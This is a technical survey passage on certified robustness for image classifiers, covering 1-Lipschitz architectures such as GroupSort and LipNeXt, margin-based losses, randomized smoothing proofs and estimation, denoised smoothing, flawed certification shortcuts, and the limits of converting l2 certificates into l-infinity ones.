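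Their alternative, GroupSort, divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, which researchers call MaxMin or MinMax, the pair (1, 3) becomes (3, 1) and the pair (5, 2) stays as it is. The output contains the same numbers as the input, so it has the same norm, and backpropagation only rearranges the gradient's entries. Sorting is nonlinear because where each number goes depends on the input. The theorem about linear functions does not apply because sorting acts on several numbers at once.

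Sorting a pair of numbers folds the plane. For example, rotating (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−2, 4)/√2, taking the absolute value of the first entry gives (2, 4)/√2, and rotating back gives (3, 1). A stack of such layers folds the input space repeatedly and applies a linear function to the result. Anil and colleagues showed that sorting in pairs and a full sort can each imitate the other, so larger groups add no expressive power in principle. The full sort was often harder to train.

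### What these networks can approximate

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot match a function whose Lipschitz constant exceeds 1, so a fairer test of an architecture is whether it can come arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

Anil and colleagues answered this with a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximation. Suppose a family of 1-Lipschitz functions meets two conditions:

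- For any two functions in the family, their maximum and their minimum are also in the family.
- For any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in the family takes those values there.

Then the family can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely. GroupSort networks meet the first condition almost automatically, because sorting computes maxima and minima.

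Brau and colleagues note that the theorem for GroupSort limits the weights in the l-infinity norm and doesn't automatically carry over to the l2 norm, which most certificates use. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) measures inputs with the l2 norm, but its limit on weights is based on the largest single output that an input of length 1 can produce. Neither result uses the spectral-norm limit that the layers above impose.

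Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, reached l2 by another route, and rehabilitated ReLU on the way. They studied residual layers of the form

x − τWᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b)

with ‖W‖ at most 1 and τ between 0 and 2. SLL belongs to the same family of designs. With a single number, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which is −|x|. This is (up to sign) the function that plain ReLU layers cannot represent under the constraint. With two numbers and W = (−1, 1)/√2, the output is (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)). A residual ReLU layer can therefore sort a pair.

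Any 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many flat pieces can be written as a maximum of minimums of linear functions with slopes of at most 1. Murari and colleagues' networks can compute it exactly by taking maxima and minima one after another. These functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely, so the networks can too. A second theorem shows that networks with a fixed width of d + 3, for inputs with d numbers, can do the same if they also have constrained linear maps between the layers. These networks use d slots to carry a copy of the input through the layers and the other three to hold running maxima and minima.

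Two restrictions limit what this means for classifiers. First, the first theorem requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but does not limit the norm of the initial map from the image into the network. Existing implementations do limit that map, and Murari and colleagues say that their proof does not cover them. Their second architecture explicitly limits every part. Second, the theorems concern functions with one output. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues could approximate every 1-Lipschitz function only with networks whose own Lipschitz constant may exceed 1. A classifier with ten classes outputs ten scores, so it is still open whether its architecture can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function from images to scores while staying 1-Lipschitz itself.

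### LipNeXt: an optimizer that stays among orthogonal matrices

The formulas in the table all add computation to every training pass, which has kept networks small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) drops them and starts with orthogonal weight matrices, which the optimizer keeps orthogonal at every update. The orthogonal matrices form a manifold, a curved surface inside the space of all matrices. Methods for moving along this manifold are old, but applying them to certified networks at this scale was new, and it allowed models with one to two billion parameters.

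An ordinary gradient step moves in a straight line and leaves the surface. The LipNeXt update avoids this as follows:

1. Compute the usual gradient G of the loss at the current matrix X.
2. Remove the part of G that points off the surface, which leaves G − X·½(XᵀG + GᵀX).
3. Turn the result into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ, scaled by the learning rate.
4. Replace X by X·exp(Δ).

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, as in SOC, and a product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the new X is a valid weight matrix.

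Computing exp(Δ) exactly at every step would be too slow, but large networks train with small steps, and the first few terms of the exponential's series are very accurate when Δ is small. Hu and colleagues stop at Δ²/2 when the size of Δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05. They go to the third power below 0.25 and to the fourth below 1, and compute the full exponential for anything larger. At a size of 0.05, stopping at Δ²/2 enlarges a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. The same truncation enlarged the vector by 12% in the SOC example, where the rotation was a full radian. SOC has to build the whole weight matrix from one exponential, while LipNeXt only needs the exponential for the latest small change.

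Tiny errors still add up over many thousands of steps, so at the end of each pass through the training data, the optimizer replaces every X with the nearest exactly orthogonal matrix. It factors X into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and keeps UVᵀ. The factorization is slow, but doing it once per pass is practical.

The optimizer also uses Lookahead, which stabilizes training by periodically averaging the current weights with those from several steps earlier. Plain averaging would break the constraint (the average of I and −I is zero), so LipNeXt returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the accumulated Δs. Leaving out either the periodic correction or Lookahead lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to about 1.6 points.

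All of this works for square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It also has no attention, the mechanism in language models, whose sensitivity has no upper limit. Pixels exchange information through a shift instead. The network divides the channels into five groups, moves four of them by one pixel (up, down, left and right) and leaves the fifth in place. In the standard setting, a quarter of the channels move. Each block computes

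RᵀS(R(X + p))

where S is the shift, R is an orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels, and p is a learned pattern that marks positions. Without S, the two matrices would cancel. R ensures that different combinations of channels move in different blocks. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length exactly and has no parameters. When Hu and colleagues removed it, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 62%.

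They justify the shift with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A distance-preserving convolution of this kind can therefore only translate the image and perhaps reverse its sign.

The printed proof treats an inequality as an equality in its last step, but a direct argument works for kernels less than half as wide as the image. A linear map that preserves lengths also preserves right angles. Two images with one bright pixel each, in different places, are at right angles, so the kernel must be at right angles to every shifted copy of itself. If the kernel had more than one non-zero entry, a copy could be shifted until only its first non-zero entry and the kernel's last one overlapped. The product of those two entries would have to be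 zero, which is impossible, so the kernel has only one non-zero entry.

The condition on size is necessary because, on a ring of four pixels, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) has four non-zero entries and still preserves the length of every input. The theorem also does not rule out orthogonal convolutions that combine several channels, such as BRONet's.

Wrapping around at the edges removes information about where the edges are. Filling in zeros would keep that information but lose some length. The learned pattern p supplies the positions directly. In Hu and colleagues' tests, wrapping worked slightly better than filling in zeros with p included.

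LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels, three quarters by default, and leaves the rest unchanged. With a share of one half, the activation can reproduce MinMax through the folding described above, because the orthogonal matrices around it can supply the rotations. Taking absolute values is also simpler for a graphics processor than sorting.

### Losses that produce large margins

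An orthogonal network with tiny margins can certify only radii too small to be useful, so the training loss has to reward large margins. An ordinary network can lower the usual loss, cross-entropy, by multiplying all its scores by a large number, but a 1-Lipschitz network has to spread its classes apart instead. Its margins are limited because the certified balls of images with different labels cannot overlap.

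The hinge loss puts the requirement most directly. To certify an image at radius ε, its margin M must exceed √2·Lε, so the loss is

max(0, √2·Lε − M)

For a 1-Lipschitz network and ε = 36/255, the target margin is 0.2. An image adds to the loss only if its margin is below this target, and the loss then grows in proportion to the shortfall.

Cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature is a smoother alternative to the hinge loss. It subtracts the offset m from the true class's score, so a low loss requires that score to exceed the others by about m. It then divides all scores by the temperature t, converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, and takes −t·log of the true class's probability. A typical offset is √2·Lε, the same as the target margin in the hinge loss.

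The temperature t determines which images most influence training. For the picture with scores of 1.9 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and 0.2 for "truck", and an offset of 0.2, the probability of "cat" is 0.51 at t = 1, so training keeps pushing for a larger margin. At t = 0.1 the probability is 0.95, and training concentrates on images that the network still gets wrong. A higher temperature therefore favours large radii over clean accuracy.

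Chiron and colleagues note that the temperature and the Lipschitz constant are interchangeable during training. Dividing the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by a temperature of 1/32 is the same as training a 32-Lipschitz network at a temperature of 1. Their method, LiST, uses this to choose the constant automatically. After each pass through the training data, it lowers the constant if the network's predicted probabilities on held-out images are overconfident and raises it if they are underconfident. This is a principled way to set the constant, but it may not give the highest certified accuracy at any particular radius.

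Leino and colleagues' GloRo nets add an "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·Lε, and train with cross-entropy over all the classes, including "abstain". The network abstains exactly when it cannot certify its answer at radius ε. For the cat picture at 36/255, "abstain" scores 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6, which is below the score for "cat", so the network answers "cat". At 108/255, "abstain" scores about 2.0, which is the highest score, so the network abstains. Because the "abstain" score increases with L, training also favors a lower L when the architecture does not fix it.

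Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA) refines this by adjusting the scores of the wrong classes separately for each image before applying cross-entropy. Training then focuses on enlarging the radius against the closest wrong class, rather than against all of them equally. LipNeXt is trained with EMMA. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius.

All these losses must divide a limited amount of margin among the images. An earlier approach subtracted a multiple of the margin from the loss, which rewards larger margins without limit. Lai and colleagues object that a few easy images can then dominate training. They support this with a theorem that a network with little capacity, such as one with a small Lipschitz constant, cannot have a margin loss on the training images far below its error rate on new ones.

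Their own loss, logit annealing, multiplies the cross-entropy with offset and temperature by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the true class and β is positive. With β = 2, an image at p = 0.51 keeps about a quarter of its loss, and one at p = 0.95 keeps 1/400. Images certified by a wide margin therefore contribute little to training, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the rest.

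On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the unlimited reward and 0.284 with annealing. The unlimited reward raised the variance of the radii by 37%, while annealing raised it by only 9%.

On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues added their changes one at a time to an earlier network, LiResNet. Together, the changes raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.3 points. The new loss accounted for 1.3 points, and a different pooling step and the block reflector layers added half a point each.

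## Randomized smoothing: a certificate from noise and voting

Randomized smoothing gets its certificate from a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image, so it doesn't constrain the network's layers. A tiny change to the image may flip the network's prediction on that image, but each class's share of the votes can only change gradually. The vote requires hundreds or thousands of passes through the network for each image.

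### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the base classifier, which takes an image and returns a class. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give under noise:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The last expression means that each value in the image gets its own random noise, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The standard method uses the same σ for every image.

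This noise is far larger than the changes it protects against, and Cohen and colleagues describe it as drowning them out. For a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an l2 length of about 194, while typical certified radii are around 1.

Suppose that under noise f returns class A with probability p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g still returns A after any change with an l2 norm below

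R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ turns that probability back into z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 70% of the noisy copies "cat", 20% "dog" and 10% "truck". Then Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.52 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) = −0.84, so the radius is 0.25 × 1.37, or 0.34. If we know only that "cat" gets at least 70%, "dog" could get as much as 30%. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives 0.26. Most implementations use this version.

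### Finding the worst base classifier

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the base classifier returns A with probability p > 1/2 under noise. To prove the guarantee, we find the base classifier with this p that would lose the most votes for A when the attacker changes the image.

1. The attacker adds δ to the image. The noisy copies now follow a Gaussian centred on x + δ instead of x. The smoothed classifier still returns A if f returns A with probability above 1/2 under this shifted Gaussian.
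2. Let S be the set of inputs for which f returns A. All we know about S is that it has probability p under the original Gaussian. We need the set with this property that has the lowest probability under the shifted one.
3. At any point z, the shifted density divided by the original density is exp(δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance.
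4. The worst S contains the points with the lowest ratios. These form a half-space, the set of all z with δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p). Any other set with probability p trades some points of the half-space for points outside it that have the same total probability under the original Gaussian. The points outside have higher ratios, so the trade can only raise the probability of A after the shift.
5. In the direction of δ, the noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The edge of the half-space lies σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x, and therefore σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ beyond x + δ. The probability of A after the shift is thus at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
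6. This is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Step 4 is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart. Here the distributions are those of the noisy copies of the original image and of the altered image.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the vote for A from 90% to 75% at worst. A change must have length at least 0.64 to lower the vote to 50%.

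With more than two classes, the same argument gives an upper bound on each rival class's share. For class B, the share after the shift is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting this bound equal to the lowest possible share for A gives the general formula for R.

The bound is tight, so the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger radius. The half-space in step 4 is a possible base classifier with the right vote share, and any change in the direction of δ that is longer than the radius flips its vote. Since δ can point in any direction, the certified region is exactly an l2 ball.

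A real network is usually less fragile than the worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a version of PGD, they found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%. So for about half the images, the certified radius was at least half the true distance to the boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing doesn't change any predictions, and R equals the true distance.

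The idea came from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics with enough noise that no single person's record has much effect on them. Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) used its inequalities to give the first proof that noise can certify a classifier. Li and colleagues then proved a larger radius using Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Both radii were smaller than the one from the worst-case argument.

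### A Lipschitz bound for any base classifier

Smoothing also produces a Lipschitz function. Let p(x) be the share of votes for A at x. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides of the bound in step 5 gives

Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ

Swapping x and x + δ gives the same limit on increases. The transformed share Φ⁻¹(p) is therefore 1/σ-Lipschitz for any base classifier. Salman et al. and Levine et al. both published this result in 2019.

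The radius R follows from a margin, as it does for a Lipschitz-bounded network. The transformed shares of A and B each change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the input moves, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit. Dividing the gap by 2/σ gives R.

A two-class certificate based on the untransformed share p could never exceed about 1.25σ, because p has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.4/σ and can be at most 0.5 above one half. The transformed share Φ⁻¹(p) has no upper limit, so the certified radius keeps growing as the vote approaches unanimity.

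### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, because this would require the network's answer for every possible noise pattern. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common class as the candidate A.
2. Run f on a large batch of new noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for A.
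3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A. This is a number low enough that, with probability at least 1 − α, it does not exceed the true p_A.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second batch has to be new because A may have won the first one partly by luck. Reusing those votes would overstate A's probability.

Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and A gets 9,900 of 10,000 votes. The observed share is 99%, but the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 98.65%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9865) is about 2.21, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.21, or about 1.1. Using the observed share instead would give 1.16. With ten times as many votes and the same 99% share, the radius would rise only to about 1.15.

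Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if f returned A for every possible input, a finite number of votes could not prove it. If the true probability of A is p, then n votes are unanimous with probability pⁿ, so n unanimous votes only establish that p_A is at least α^(1/n). The largest radius that n votes can certify is therefore σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001:

| Unanimous votes | Largest certified radius |
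|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in votes adds less to the certified radius than the one before, and certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes. The table shows that 1,000 votes are plenty for a modest radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximate formula for how the expected radius depends on the number of votes, and operators can use it to choose that number.

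A larger σ allows a larger certified radius but makes the images harder to recognize, so the classifier gets fewer right. With 100,000 votes, the largest possible radius is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 3.8 at σ = 1.

### What "probabilistic" means and what it costs

A smoothing certificate is probabilistic because the votes are random. With α = 0.001, the chance that sampling produces too large a radius is at most 0.1%, so we should expect at most ten wrong certificates among 10,000 images. When a certificate is right, no change inside the ball alters g's answer, so the 0.1% is not the share of attacks that succeed.

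Lowering α reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

The certificate applies to g, the vote over all possible noise, but a deployed system can only sample a finite number of votes. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure returns the leading class if its lead is statistically significant and abstains otherwise. The probability that it returns a class other than g's is at most α. On ImageNet it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can look for a change to the input, just inside the certified radius, that brings the vote close to 50–50. The change can't alter g's answer, but it can make the system abstain most of the time.

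Certification is slow. With 100,000 votes, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on one graphics card, so they certified only 500 images from the ImageNet test set. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images this way would take about 42 hours, while Leino and colleagues certified them in under half a second with a Lipschitz-bounded network. Prediction without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 votes on ImageNet.

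### Base classifiers that tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is small if noise splits the votes among classes. This happens with ordinary networks because noisy images look very different from the images they trained on. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that when a CIFAR-10 network had trained only on clean images, the correct class won a certified majority for 8.4% of test images at σ = 0.5. With noise in training, this rose to 63.4%.

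The simplest remedy is therefore to add Gaussian noise with the same σ to the training images, as Lecuyer and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues did. A stronger one is SmoothAdv (2019), which applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. It averages the base classifier's predicted probabilities over several noisy copies of an image and uses PGD to find a small change that lowers the average for the correct class. The base classifier then trains on noisy copies of the altered image. As in ordinary adversarial training, PGD may miss the worst change. This can reduce the certified radius but cannot invalidate the certificate, which is computed from the trained network's predictions on noisy copies.

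*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes two other training methods. MACER trains the network to enlarge the certified radius directly, and consistency training rewards stable predictions under noise.

All of these methods require training a special classifier. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes it possible to use an existing one by removing the noise first:

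f(x + ε) = classifier(denoiser(x + ε))

The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together are just another base classifier.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, noticed that a suitable denoiser already existed. Diffusion models, which generate images, learn to remove Gaussian noise from pictures. At step t of its noise schedule, such a model trains on

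x_t = √α_t·x + √(1 − α_t)·(standard Gaussian noise)

where α_t (unrelated to the error probability α) falls from near 1 to near 0 as t rises. Smoothing produces x plus σ times standard noise. Multiplying this by √α_t gives the image the right weight, and the noise matches as well if √α_t·σ = √(1 − α_t), which means

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

The operator finds the step with this α_t, multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, runs the denoiser and classifies the result. Many diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles every distance. Noise with σ = 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale becomes σ = 1, which requires α_t = 0.5. The operator must also halve the certified radius to convert it back to the 0 to 1 scale.

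A diffusion model normally generates an image by removing noise gradually over hundreds of steps. Carlini and colleagues run the denoiser only once and use its estimate of the clean image. This is faster and also made the classifier more accurate. They suggest that the first pass already has all the available information about the image. Each later step adds a little fresh noise, which can only destroy information, and the denoiser then replaces the missing details with invented ones.

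Carlini and colleagues built their basic system without training any models, and it raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 by 14 percentage points. However, every vote requires a pass through a large diffusion model as well as the classifier. Their CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy images per second on a data-centre graphics card, so 100,000 votes took about two minutes.

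The denoiser also makes mistakes. If the true noise is σu and the denoiser estimates it as σv, the classifier receives x + σ(u − v). The leftover error grows with σ and can produce pictures unlike any the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues make the classifier more tolerant of these errors. They start from random noise, adjust it with PGD-like steps until the denoised picture confuses the classifier as much as possible, and train the classifier on that picture.

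### Adapting the noise to the image

The best σ varies widely from image to image, but choosing it separately for each image breaks the standard proof. The proof compares two Gaussians of the same width, and the attacker's change to the image might also change the choice of σ.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that σ doesn't have to be the same everywhere, as long as it is constant throughout the certified ball. They guarantee this by smoothing the choice of σ too:

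1. One network looks at noisy copies of the image and votes on which σ from a short list to use. The usual procedure certifies a radius within which the result of this vote cannot change.
2. A second network votes on the class, using noise of the chosen σ. This gives another certified radius.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

For example, if the choice of σ is certified to a radius of 0.8 and the class to 1.1, the certificate covers a radius of 0.8. Each vote has an allowed error probability of α/2, so the total stays within α even if the two errors are related. For 100,000 unanimous votes, halving α lowers the maximum certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ.

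To train the first network, Sun and colleagues certify training images at every σ on the list, using only 100 votes each time, and label each image with the σ that gives the largest radius. The extra vote adds about 60% to the computation needed at run time. Some earlier methods instead stored a region around each image they had processed and kept σ fixed inside it, so the answer for one image could depend on which images came before.

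Differential privacy also provides a way to adapt the denoising. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) start from pure noise and denoise it step by step, nudging each intermediate picture towards the real image. Each nudge reveals a little about the image through noise of some size σᵢ. By a rule from differential privacy, the nudges together reveal no more than a single view of the image through noise of size σ, provided the sum of the 1/σᵢ² is at most 1/σ². Two nudges at σᵢ = 0.71 therefore count as one view at σ = 0.5. The nudging stops when the sum reaches this limit, and the radius formula is the same as before. On 250 ImageNet pictures, the method certified more correct labels than one-shot denoising at σ = 1.5 and σ = 2, but fewer at σ = 1.

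### Cheaper passes, fewer votes and tighter bounds

One way to make smoothing faster is to combine the denoiser and the classifier in a single network. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train such a network in two stages. In the first, they add two slightly different amounts of the same noise pattern to a clean image. The network learns similar internal representations for the two noisy versions, and different ones for versions of other images. Since the amounts of noise range from almost none to almost total, this links each noisy image to its clean original through a chain of small steps. A second loss on clean images stops the network from settling on trivial representations.

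In the second stage, the network learns class labels from noisy images. It can then classify a noisy image in one pass without producing a denoised image. Lei and colleagues report that, compared with diffusion-based smoothing, this reduced computation by an average factor of 85 and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 5.3 points. One earlier diffusion method took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet image using 10,000 noisy copies.

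Another approach is to take fewer votes. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that stop sampling once the radius estimate is stable, give easy images a smaller budget, or reuse results from a related classifier. An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a number of votes fixed in advance, so checking it repeatedly and stopping when it looks good makes it more likely to be wrong. Confidence sequences avoid this problem because their bounds hold for every number of votes simultaneously. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a method of this kind certified a CIFAR-10 image in 1.2 seconds instead of 9.8, and certified accuracy stayed within a percentage point at every radius tested.

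Better statistics can also certify more from the same votes. The simple formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives no certificate when A has less than half the votes. But if A has 45% and no other class has more than 20%, the formula that uses both shares gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5. To use it, the operator needs a lower bound for A and upper bounds for all the other classes, and any of these bounds could fail. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing α by the number of bounds. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and α = 0.001, each bound may fail with probability at most one in a million, which makes all the bounds looser.

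Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, use a counterexample to show that dividing α by only two, as some earlier work did, is invalid. The data determine which class comes second, so bounding just the apparent runner-up isn't enough. They instead use a small first batch of votes to sort the classes into groups. The leader, the runner-up and any other frequent classes each get their own group, and all the rest share one. No class can have a larger share than its whole group, so a single bound covers hundreds of rare classes. With four groups, each bound gets α/4 instead of α/1,000.

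Delattre and colleagues also derive a new radius that uses the base classifier's Lipschitz constant. This gives up one of smoothing's main advantages, which is that it requires no knowledge of the base classifier.

### Shortcuts that change the guarantee

Seemingly harmless changes to the vote can invalidate the certificate. Suppose a system discards nine out of ten noisy copies, perhaps because they look unrealistic, and 90% of the remaining votes are for A. Putting 0.9 into the simple formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) points out that the smoothing proof limits the probability of a fixed event under the full Gaussian, not the share of votes among the copies the system keeps. The attacker's change may also affect which copies it keeps.

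The probability that the system keeps a copy and f labels it A is only 0.09, and the probability that it keeps a copy and f labels it B is 0.01. Both events are fixed, so the proof applies to them. The formula with both shares then gives a valid radius of 0.49σ, well under half the naive radius.

Lin and colleagues replace the noisy passes altogether. Their method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, runs the network once on the clean image and computes J, the rate at which the features entering the last layer change with each pixel. It then estimates the effect of noise as follows:

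1. Treat the network up to its last layer as linear around the image. Gaussian noise in the pixels then produces approximately Gaussian noise in the scores, with a covariance of σ²WJJᵀWᵀ, where W is the last layer's weight matrix. Lin and colleagues add terms for uncertainty about W.
2. Use a formula called the Laplace bridge to convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of class probabilities.
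3. Draw 100,000 lists from it and count how often A has the highest probability.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound from this count and put it into σΦ⁻¹(p).

Drawing these lists takes far less computation than running the network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, the time for one certificate fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

But the confidence bound accounts only for random error in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues bound the error of step 2 when the scores vary little, but they don't reduce the radius to allow for it. Step 1 is accurate only for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 28.

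Their results suggest that the difference is large. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires A to win at least 84% of the votes. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, counting real votes certified the correct class at this radius for 0.8% of test images, while the Laplace-bridged method reported 81.1%. Most of the radii it reported therefore can't be valid certificates for the smoothed classifier g. The smoothing theorem doesn't certify the approximation's own predictions either, because it applies to the average of one fixed function under noise, and the linear approximation is a different function for every image.

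Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also reduce certification to one pass, but they acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker. Their proxy certificate is a quick test, such as whether the network's top score exceeds a threshold. They tune the threshold on unlabelled clean images so that, on average over future images, the test approves an altered prediction at most a fraction α of the time.

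The attacker makes this harder because altered images differ from the clean ones used for tuning. Zargarbashi and colleagues solve this by adding noise before the test and applying the smoothing theorem to its error rate. With σ = 0.5, tuning the test to a 2.7% error rate on clean images guarantees an error rate of at most 5% when an attacker makes changes of up to 0.14.

An ordinary smoothing certificate limits the chance of error for each image, while a proxy certificate limits it only on average, so the errors may all fall on one class or one kind of picture. An attacker who can choose which images to alter might look for those images. The guarantee would then no longer apply, because it assumes the clean images come from the same distribution as the tuning set.

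In the ImageNet tests, with the limit set at 5%, the proxy approved 56% of images at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. It used 51 passes, one for the certificate and 50 to choose the label, while ordinary smoothing used 2,000. Running the full procedure whenever the proxy rejected an image raised the share of approved images to 72%, at an average of 829 passes, but the guarantee still held only on average over images.

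## Theorems on how large the radius can be and what it costs

Gaussian smoothing and most Lipschitz-bounded networks certify l2 balls, but many benchmarks let the attacker change every pixel slightly, which requires an l-infinity ball. On large images, an l2 certificate covers only a tiny l-infinity ball. Three papers from 2020 proved, under different assumptions, that using another kind of noise for smoothing cannot avoid this if the certificate relies only on vote shares. Researchers also disagree about whether robustness has to reduce accuracy, and the two sides' theorems make different assumptions about the data.

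### From an l2 radius to an l-infinity radius

Changing each of an image's d values by s gives a perturbation with l2 norm √(d·s²) = s√d. An l2 certificate of radius r covers all such perturbations only if s√d is at most r. The largest l-infinity ball inside an l2 ball of radius r therefore has radius r/√d.

For a 224 by 224 colour image from ImageNet, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. A certified l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity radius of 0.5/388, or 0.0013, which is about a third of one grey level. Image files store whole grey levels, so the smallest change an attacker can make to a value is one level. The certificate covers a change of that size in up to 16,256 values, about 11% of the image, but not in every value at once.

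The loss is smaller for small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the same l2 radius covers a change of up to 2.3 grey levels in every value. To cover the common l∞ benchmark radius of 8/255, an l2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Smoothing with 100,000 votes can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, so on ImageNet it would need σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

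The same conversion applies to Lipschitz-bounded networks. On a 224 by 224 image, their usual l2 test radius of 36/255 guarantees robustness only to l-infinity changes of less than a tenth of a grey level. The classifier may withstand much larger l-infinity changes than the certificate guarantees.

### Noise that hides a change to every pixel

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. For l-infinity, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, showed how much noise this would take. They consider noise that works for every base classifier: whenever the top class's vote share leads the runner-up's by more than δ, no change of up to ε per pixel can alter the answer. They proved that the variance of such noise, averaged over the pixels, must be at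 least

(ε²d/800)·(1 − δ)/δ²

The required standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to √d, while pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The proof runs as follows:

1. The noisy copies of an image and of its altered version form two clouds. If the clouds differed too much, a base classifier that told them apart would break the guarantee. No set of images may therefore have a probability that differs by more than δ between the clouds.
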